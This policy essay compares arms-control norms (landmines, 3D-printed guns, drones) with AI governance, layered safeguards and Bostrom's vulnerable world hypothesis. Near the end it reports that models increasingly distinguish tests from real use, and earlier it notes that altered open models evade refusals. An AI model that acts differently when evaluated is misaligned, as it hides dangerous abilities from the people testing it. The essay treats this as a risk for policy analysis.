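The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits a whole class of weapon, the anti-personnel mine. Its members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer them, or help anyone else do so. Mines are cheap and simple, and armed groups make their own from common materials, so the treaty could not have worked by controlling a scarce input.

The Mine Ban Treaty changed what governments do. Its members have destroyed over 55 million anti-personnel mines from their stockpiles. More than 50 countries once produced these mines, but Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense* names only four countries outside the treaty that appeared to be actively producing them in 2025: India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea. The norm also influenced some countries that never joined. The United States, for example, exported no anti-personnel mines for three decades,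 until it sent some to Ukraine in late 2024.

Members' conduct is a fairer test of the treaty's success than casualties. For most of the treaty's history, confirmed use of mines by a member government was very rare. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the highest number since 2020 and about twice the low of 2013. But that count includes casualties from other explosives left over from wars, and ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to Myanmar and Syria, neither of which had joined the treaty when most of their mines were laid.

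### Why five countries left

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they would leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. The last withdrawal, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026. All five countries border Russia, which never joined and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. The Swedish defence research agency (FOI) studied Finland's decision in *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*. The study gives most weight to a new assessment of Russian tactics based on the war in Ukraine. It also identifies political shifts in Finland and the United States, and Finland's population and economy, as factors.

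Finland plans to buy a million mines for €100 million, according to *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026). MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) says that clearance teams destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines worldwide in 2025. At that rate, destroying a million mines would take almost nine years.

The treaty still affects Finland, even though Finland has left it. Because Finland destroyed its old stock, it has to restart production, which Zaghloul expects in 2028, two years after the withdrawal took effect. It also has to plan joint defence with Sweden, which remains a member and interprets the treaty strictly. FOI expects this to complicate cooperation between the two armies.

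Ukraine can't leave in the same way, because a member at war when its notice period ends stays bound until the war is over. It has instead declared the treaty "suspended", which Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) calls unlawful. There are signs that Ukraine has used new mines, some apparently dropped by drones, although Global Issues' *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025) says the extent is unclear.

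The five governments had a serious military argument. Mines slow an invading army, and a small country next to a large one gives up more by renouncing them than Canada or Portugal does. Chemical weapons are less useful against troops with protective equipment, which may be why the convention on them has kept all its members. A norm is weakest when a state believes that its enemy already ignores the norm and that breaking it would help the state survive. Governments that value an AI model for their own defence will probably reason the same way.

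### Promises by armed groups

Rebel groups can't join treaties, so since 2000 the Swiss organisation Geneva Call has invited armed groups to sign a "Deed of Commitment" that bans anti-personnel mines and allows outsiders to check compliance. More than 50 groups have signed. The Sudan People's Liberation Movement was one of the first, in 2001. Sudan's government ratified the Mine Ban Treaty two years later, when it no longer had to fear that only its own side would give up mines. South Sudan, which the movement went on to govern, joined the treaty in 2011.

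Armed groups that hope to govern have good reasons to sign the deed. Their own supporters farm the land where they would lay mines, and a public promise not to use them makes the groups look more like a government. But the deed's effect is hard to measure, because the groups most willing to sign are probably those that needed mines least. Islamic State, which laid improvised mines across whole towns, had no interest in signing. According to Human Rights Watch, non-state groups used mines in at least 13 countries during 2024 and the first half of 2025.

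The same approach could work for armed drones. Myanmar's resistance groups want foreign recognition and depend on local support, so they might promise not to attack schools and clinics. An outside monitor could investigate strikes on such places, but nobody could verify a promise to give up the drones themselves, because they are also used as cameras.

### The UN programme on small arms

UN members adopted a Programme of Action on small arms in 2001. According to UN News' *From Libyan deserts to 3D-printed guns*, it commits them to strengthen their laws, secure their stockpiles, combat trafficking and help each other. They must also exercise "effective control" over gun production. That was a reasonable goal when guns were made in factories, but Nicolin and colleagues point out that 3D printing makes it increasingly hard to meet.

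The programme, like the International Tracing Instrument, is a political commitment, so a state that ignores it breaks no law. The Arms Trade Treaty is binding but mainly covers transfers between countries, so it hardly affects someone printing a gun at home.

The UN's expert group on small arms technology must recommend how to apply the UN's small arms programme to plastic, modular and printed guns. It first met in New York on 4 and 5 June 2026, during the programme's biennial meeting. According to a summary by its chair, Michael Imran Kanu of Sierra Leone, participants discussed criminalising design files, blocking software, police training, and working with printer makers, delivery firms and social media companies to flag risks and remove files (United Nations, 2026).

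The summary doesn't commit anyone to these ideas, and Kanu stressed that it did not represent a consensus. The group will meet again in 2028 and has until 2030, 17 years after the first printed gun, to agree on recommendations, which any one government can block. Kanu acknowledged that changes in how guns are made and trafficked are outpacing the group's timetable.

The biennial meeting ended in a procedural fight that had little to do with printed guns. The United States objected to passages on technology transfer and hiring, among others, and Iran objected to references to maritime issues. Both wanted separate votes on the paragraphs they disliked. Delegates refused by 94 votes to three, with 24 abstentions, then adopted the whole document by 128 votes to one, with one abstention. Shooting News Weekly's *‘We Have Lawyers’*, an account sympathetic to the gun lobby, says the United States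 opposed the document.

The programme had the support of 128 governments, but the United States, the world's largest civilian gun market, rejected parts of the text. *Report on the Ninth Biennial Meeting of States* (2026), by an observer from the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi International, describes the discussions as mostly constructive and notes that participants said little about drones or AI.

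The programme's most useful result may be cooperation among police. UNIDIR found that intelligence on printed guns doesn't seem to be shared beyond regional exchanges. A known design or a suspicious seller can appear on several continents at once, and governments can share information about them without settling their political disputes.

### UN principles on terrorist drones

The Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee adopted the non-binding Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles on drones in December 2023. The principles encourage governments to assess the threat, update their laws, work with manufacturers and sellers, share information and respect human rights when they respond.

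Since 2001, Security Council Resolution 1373 has legally required states to stop the supply of weapons to terrorists. But a camera drone isn't obviously a weapon until somebody arms it, so a government could allow careless sales without clearly breaking the resolution. The principles help by describing what a careful government would do. They would help more if they set a minimum standard that outsiders could check, such as requiring shops to record serial numbers.

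### What AI developers expect of one another

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to define risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep those risks within limits. The signatories included Meta, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.AI), which all publish open models. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of safety commitments from a Chinese industry alliance.

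A promise becomes a norm only when breaking it has consequences. Meta doesn't seem to have lost customers or partners for not publishing a safety assessment of Llama 4, and developers worldwide kept downloading DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models too.

Official standards don't yet fill the gap. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which its standards body revised in 2025, covers the misuse of open models and of knowledge about weapons, but it is only guidance. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 explains how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess risks and keep records. It sets no limit on what a model can do, so a company could comply fully and still publish a dangerous model. The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework comes closer to a usable rule, though each developer applies it to itself.

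There are signs of a norm that defenders should get a head start. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview, and Z.AI delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for a similar reason. Competitors in rival countries thus accepted the same principle, even if they disagreed about how long defenders need.

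Even near-universal support for a norm may not be enough. If nine out of ten countries give up landmines, people in those nine countries are safer. But if one developer out of ten publishes a dangerous model, people can misuse it even though the other nine developers withheld theirs.

In 2024 more than 170 scientists who work on AI protein design chose an easier goal, pledging to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders. Each signature has some effect by itself because it moves business towards those companies, and one scientist who breaks the pledge doesn't undo everyone else's restraint.

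### Borrowing from arms control

Some researchers want governments to treat AI as a subject for arms control. In April 2026, more than 100 experts from governments, AI companies and universities met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) explain that the aim is to agree on restraint before a technology is in military use. They think traditional treaties fit AI poorly because its main effects may come through the systems it changes rather than objects that inspectors can count.

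The organisers later published seven principles, including that people must keep meaningful control over the use of nuclear weapons and that developers must help to anticipate risks. The first is clear enough to tell whether a government has broken it, but others, such as the principle that AI must protect human survival, are too broad to show that a company has violated them. Shaw and colleagues report that several leading AI companies support continuing the process. A second conference is due in April 2027.

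Verification is the older problem, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) looks for lessons in the early 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban. The dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union had come down to how many inspections to allow each year, and they never settled it. That summer they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, but not tests underground. The equivalent for open models would be to regulate only publication, which everybody can see, because nobody outside a company can see its private research.

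Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control altogether. They stress how much AI could add to a state's power, which is why the United States and China invest so heavily in it. This is a strong objection to limits on what states may develop for themselves, but a much weaker one to an agreement not to publish models that help amateurs make pathogens. Neither government gains power when terrorists obtain a pathogen.

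Pan and Cheng propose financial incentives instead. They argue that nuclear-style inspections can't work because cheap open models have made it impossible to verify who uses a model and for what. They would tax AI products according to their potential to contribute to chemical, biological or nuclear risks, and developers could offset the tax by funding or building tools against proliferation. A club of responsible countries and companies could trade chips freely among themselves and impose tariffs on outsiders.

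The tax is appealing because it falls on developers, who can be found, rather than on anonymous users, but setting the rate would be very hard. If a model added a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack costing $100 billion, the expected harm would be $10 million a year. Experts could easily put the chance at one in 1,000 or one in a million, which would make the tax $100 million or $100,000. Pan and Cheng concede that the risk may be hard to measure precisely. The club looks more practical because it only requires deciding which developers have tested their models properly.

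### Whether norms reach the people who do harm

The obvious objection to these norms and agreements is that terrorists and criminals don't care what respectable people think. Islamic State used chemical weapons although almost every government had banned them. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained chemists among its members.

Attackers may ignore norms, but they usually depend on people who care about them. An INTERPOL official told the UN expert group that printed guns rely on a wider ecosystem, including printer makers, online platforms, payment providers and delivery companies, according to a second transcript from the United Nations (2026). Most of these businesses have a reputation to protect and earn almost nothing from illegal guns. Even opponents of gun control seem to agree that such firms respond to pressure. Shooting News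 Weekly objected to a draft proposal for an industry code of conduct on the grounds that shippers, banks and insurers would abandon the lawful gun trade. The concern is fair, since pressure over illegal guns can spread to lawful business.

The case for norms is weaker once an attacker has a copy of the file. Norms among hosting platforms can keep the file's author from reaching an audience on those platforms, but they can't stop people from sharing it elsewhere. For example, people still shared the hacking tool ARTEX after GitHub removed it.

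Open models may also reduce the number of people an attacker needs. Suppose a plot requires five helpers, and each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 59 per cent. If a model can do the work of three of them, that chance rises to 81 per cent. Close friends or members of a cult would be less likely to report each other than this assumes, but needing fewer helpers would still make a report less likely. A company that runs a closed model can train it to refuse and can alert the police, which partly replaces the safeguard that human helpers provide. Someone who runs an altered open model at home avoids both the refusals and the risk that a company will report them.

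## Combining the measures and testing whether they work

Several weak measures can together prevent most of the harm, even though no single norm, defence or sales rule stops every attacker. How much they prevent depends on whether the same attackers get past all of them.

### How partial measures add up

An attack succeeds only if it gets through every stage, from obtaining the item to beating the defences, so the expected harm is

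attempts × chance of passing stage 1 × chance of passing stage 2 × … × damage per success

Suppose there are four measures, one at each stage, and each stops 30 per cent of the attempts that reach it. If they work independently, 24 per cent of attempts get through all four (0.7 to the power of four), compared with 70 per cent for any one measure alone. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI safety techniques. Two techniques that each fail one time in ten are as good as one that fails one time in 100, provided their failures are unrelated.

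They are often related. Take 100 attackers and four measures that could each stop 30 of them. If all four stop the same 30 careless people, the other 70 get through. If the measures stop different people, together they can stop all 100. A government should therefore choose measures with different weaknesses, even if some are less effective individually. Gomes compares five threats from open-weight models with four kinds of control (hardware, software, institutions and legal liability) and finds that no single kind deals with all five. Liability, for instance, influences companies but does little about misuse by people who aren't in business.

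A single workaround can also defeat several measures. Someone who runs an altered model at home avoids the use licence, the identity check, the refusal training and the monitoring. In the table below, some attackers know a workaround that defeats every measure, and each measure stops 30 per cent of the other attackers who reach it.

| Attackers who know the workaround | Get past four measures | Get past ten measures |
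|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 3% |
| 10% | 32% | 13% |
| 30% | 47% | 32% |

However many measures the government adds, the share of people who get through can't fall below the share who know the workaround. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on safeguards for generative AI, proves a general version of this result and concludes that, beyond that point, only reducing the common cause of failure helps.

Systems from separate suppliers don't necessarily fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs that people had written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. People with similar training made similar mistakes. AI models also make similar mistakes. In a study of twelve models on 224 programming problems, combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than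 half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. A hospital that has one model write its software, a second check it and a third attack it is therefore less safe than it would be if the three models' failures were independent.

Attackers can also switch methods. If four measures cut attacks with printed guns from 100 to 24, but half of the 76 people they stop use converted pistols instead, 62 attacks still happen. The number of attempts can change too. If a better tool quadruples it, the 24 attacks become 96, almost as many as before the measures, though without them there would be 400.

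### Limited and catastrophic harm

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 independent attempts produce one success on average and have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.99^100). One success with a home-made pistol may mean a death, and a country can carry on while it improves its policy, but one success with an engineered disease may kill millions.

| Chance of success per attempt | Average successes in 100 attempts | Chance of at least one |
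|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.24% (after the four measures above) | 0.24 | 21% |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 1% |

Gun policy can aim to lower the average number of shootings, so four mediocre measures that together prevent three quarters of them would be a great success. For a pandemic, the last column matters more, and a 21 per cent chance of disaster is still intolerable. Reducing it to 1 per cent would take 13 independent measures that each stop 30 per cent of attempts. If 2 per cent of attackers knew a way around all of the measures, no number of them would get it that low.

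Experience with guns and drones therefore applies only in part to the worst misuse of AI. It is a good guide to how people behave. Sellers trust paperwork, buyers find new suppliers, and one skilled person shares a workaround with everybody else. It also applies fairly directly to fraud and most hacking, where attempts are frequent and the damage is usually limited. But most of the gun and drone measures that seem worthwhile let many attackers through, and governments have been able to adjust them after each failure, which may not be possible with a pandemic.

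*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about closing the gap with defences alone. But the number of attempts also matters, and very few people have ever tried to start a pandemic. With five attempts instead of 100, the chance of at least one success is about 5 per cent. Measures that keep the number of capable people small, such as withholding a dangerous model or checking every DNA order, are more useful here than they would be for pistols.

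### Testing whether a measure works

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench a policy that doesn't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, people may suffer harm in the meantime. One response is to introduce a measure as a trial, with a way to end it.

A country that wants ammunition dealers to check buyers and limit bulk sales should first record a baseline of several years, using consistent definitions. American figures for ghost guns are hard to interpret partly because police were still learning to recognise and report them.

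The government also has to choose how to measure success. Seizures are a poor measure, because they rise when there are more illegal cartridges and also when police search harder. The number of people shot is closer to what the policy is for. The street price of illegal cartridges is useful too, since it should go up if they become harder to get. Test buyers can show whether dealers make the checks.

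Next, the government needs to know what would have happened without the rule. It could draw lots to decide which half of the country's regions start first. In this invented example, the two halves begin with the same number of shootings:

| | Shootings in the year before | Shootings in the year after |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with the rule | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| Regions still waiting | 2,000 | 1,600 |

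Shootings fell by 30 per cent in the regions with the rule and by 20 per cent in those without it, so the rule probably prevented about 200 shootings, not the full drop of 600 that a minister might announce. If knife attacks rose by 80 more in the regions with the rule than in the others, some attackers probably switched weapons, and the net benefit would be 120 fewer attacks. Buyers may also travel to regions where the rule hasn't started yet. This would push up shootings there and make the rule look more effective than it was, so the evaluators should check whether towns near the regional borders have a different pattern.

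The size of the trial matters because with a hundredth as many shootings, the comparison would be between 14 and 16, a difference that could easily be luck. Starting the rule in three or four groups of regions, with six months between groups, gives further evidence. If shootings drop in each group soon after its own start date, a national trend is an unlikely explanation.

The law should state in advance what result would end the policy. For example, the policy might lapse after three years unless shootings had fallen by at least 5 per cent relative to the comparison regions and dealers had wrongly refused fewer than one lawful buyer in 1,000. The law should also say what happens if the result is unclear, perhaps by allowing one more year. Without these rules, supporters can take a fall in shootings as proof that the policy works and a rise as proof that the country needs more of it. New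 York's and California's printer laws contain conditions that could prevent a sales ban, but these concern whether blocking is feasible, not whether it reduces shootings.

An open-weight release is harder to study because everyone can download the model on the same day, which leaves no comparison region. Governments can still stagger their response. They could randomly choose half of a country's hospital groups to be the first to get help installing software fixes, then compare how long each half takes to install them and how many computer break-ins each suffers.

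Catastrophic harm is so rare that even a perfect comparison would have almost no cases to count. A country with a one-in-four risk of a biological attack each year would still have about a 6 per cent chance of going ten years without one, so a decade without an attack is weak evidence of safety. The government therefore has to test each stage separately, by sending DNA suppliers harmless orders that should trigger a check, or by timing the delivery of masks to every hospital. Tests of the AI models are becoming less dependable. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

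### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Some technologies might be too dangerous for any combination of ordinary measures to control. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Before the 1930s, nobody knew that nuclear bombs would need a scarce material, and if the physics had been different, nobody could have changed it.

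The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when countries' vital interests are at stake.
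- People have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Individuals could cause it if moderate harm became extremely easy or extreme harm became moderately easy. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but a single group of that size could cause devastation if the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions.

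Bostrom doubts that persuasion or deterrence could solve this problem. Halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause it with a new technology. Suppose one person in a million is willing, or about 8,000 worldwide, and the number needed is equally likely to be in the ones, tens, hundreds or thousands. Halving the 8,000 helps only if the number needed is between 4,000 and 8,000. That is about 8 per cent of the range from one to 8,000 on a logarithmic scale (log 2 / log 8,000), so the risk falls by about 8 per cent.

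General protection would therefore require extremely effective preventive policing, and global governance strong enough to make every country take part. Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they come in and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can ask the wearer for an explanation or send the police. At $140 a person, the system would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, which Bostrom puts at less than 1 per cent of world output. It would also have to be in place before the dangerous discovery, since there might be only days or hours to react.

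### Abuse, error and feasibility

A government with such a system could use it against its opponents. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, point out that governments have often used fear to justify emergency powers and then kept them. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it still broadly underpins American surveillance. A threat to all of humanity could be used to justify far greater powers. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, worry that a global security elite would decide what counts as protecting humanity and serve its own interests. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI has made mass surveillance much cheaper and less labour-intensive, and notes that it has spread beyond authoritarian states.

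Surveillance might even create more of the people it is meant to stop. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule radicalises some of its victims. The effect takes its name from a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence for how often this happens, but even a rare effect would matter if a single attacker could cause a catastrophe. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that governments can identify the dangerous ones. Anyone who made a good map would have to be careful about publishing it.

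The system would both flag innocent people and miss real plotters. Suppose it catches 99 per cent of the 8,000 plotters and wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000 each year. It would flag about eight million innocent people, roughly 1,000 for every real plotter. Software that looks for rare gun parts has the same problem on a smaller scale. Many of the eight million cases might end with a short conversation. But the system would also miss 80 plotters, and if each could destroy a city, catching 99 per cent of them would not be enough.

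Governments seem unlikely to agree to any of this. Bostrom argues that if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to stay out. Yet the UN's small arms group has until 2030 just to agree on recommendations about 3D-printed guns. Bostrom also points out that the Cold War superpowers failed to get rid of their nuclear weapons, even though both accepted that the danger was real.

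Some writers hope that surveillance could be designed to prevent abuse. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the hypothesis seriously and is extremely hesitant about surveillance as a remedy, but asks whether it could come with strong guarantees of liberty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests AI monitors whose memories are wiped, and Bostrom suggests requiring permission from several independent bodies before the system can operate. Such safeguards would help against an official who snoops, but much less against a government that controlled all the bodies or changed the rules.

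Bostrom's conclusion is more cautious than the Panopticon suggests. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He offers the hypothesis as one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, which other reasons might outweigh. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues against the plan, but its writer conceded this point after a reader objected. Bostrom also warns that despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and that constantly watched people might become timid and conventional. In a 2023 UnHerd interview with Florence Read, he said that a global surveillance dystopia nobody could overthrow might itself count as an existential catastrophe.

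He suggests starting with narrower steps, such as background checks in certain laboratories, stricter customer checks by biotech suppliers, and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. These seem much easier to defend than universal surveillance because they affect thousands of specialists instead of billions of people, and a government can test and repeal them. They would fail against a weapon that anyone could make from household goods, but nobody has shown that such a weapon is possible. Cremer and Kemp warn against multiplying a tiny, uncertain probability by an enormous loss and treating the result as a reason to act, since that method could justify almost anything.

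### Who bears the burden

Every measure also costs people who have done nothing wrong:

| Measure | Who bears most of the burden | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding model weights | Researchers, small firms and countries with few data centres | The ability to study, adapt and run the model themselves |
| Design bans and blocking | Printer owners, journalists and researchers | Harmless print jobs, and sometimes legal safety |
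| Seller and end-use checks | Buyers and small traders | Time, privacy and some lawful sales |
| Tracing | Anyone whose purchases or devices leave records | Anonymity |
| Defences | Taxpayers and people who live near the defences | Money, and safety from jamming or falling debris |
| Norms | Lawful firms in an unpopular trade | Banking, delivery or hosting services |
| Universal surveillance | Everybody | Privacy, and possibly the means to oppose a government |

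How the burdens are spread matters as well as their total. If a million buyers each spend two minutes on an identity check, they lose about 33,000 hours in total, but hardly anyone notices. A ban that puts one harmless hobbyist in prison for four years takes about as many hours from a single person.

The people burdened by a restriction often have no say in it. When an American company withholds a model, other American companies can usually rent something similar nearby. Gomes cites figures that put roughly three quarters of the world's AI computing power in the United States and about 15 per cent in China, so a ministry in Brazil has far fewer alternatives. Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, and so writes from the perspective of those who would bear this burden.

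Some burdens are also easier to lift than others. If a legislature repeals a check on ammunition buyers, they no longer have to queue for it. It is much harder to be sure nobody has kept a copy of the buyers' records, just as a developer can't recall published weights. Seller checks and tracing should therefore come with a date by which dealers and police must delete records they don't need, but deleting them too soon would make tracing impossible.

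Cremer and Kemp want such trade-offs judged more democratically, because the researchers who study catastrophic risk are few and unrepresentative. Before the first region starts the ammunition trial, a panel of randomly chosen citizens could hear from shooting victims, hunters and dealers, then decide how many wrongful refusals are acceptable.
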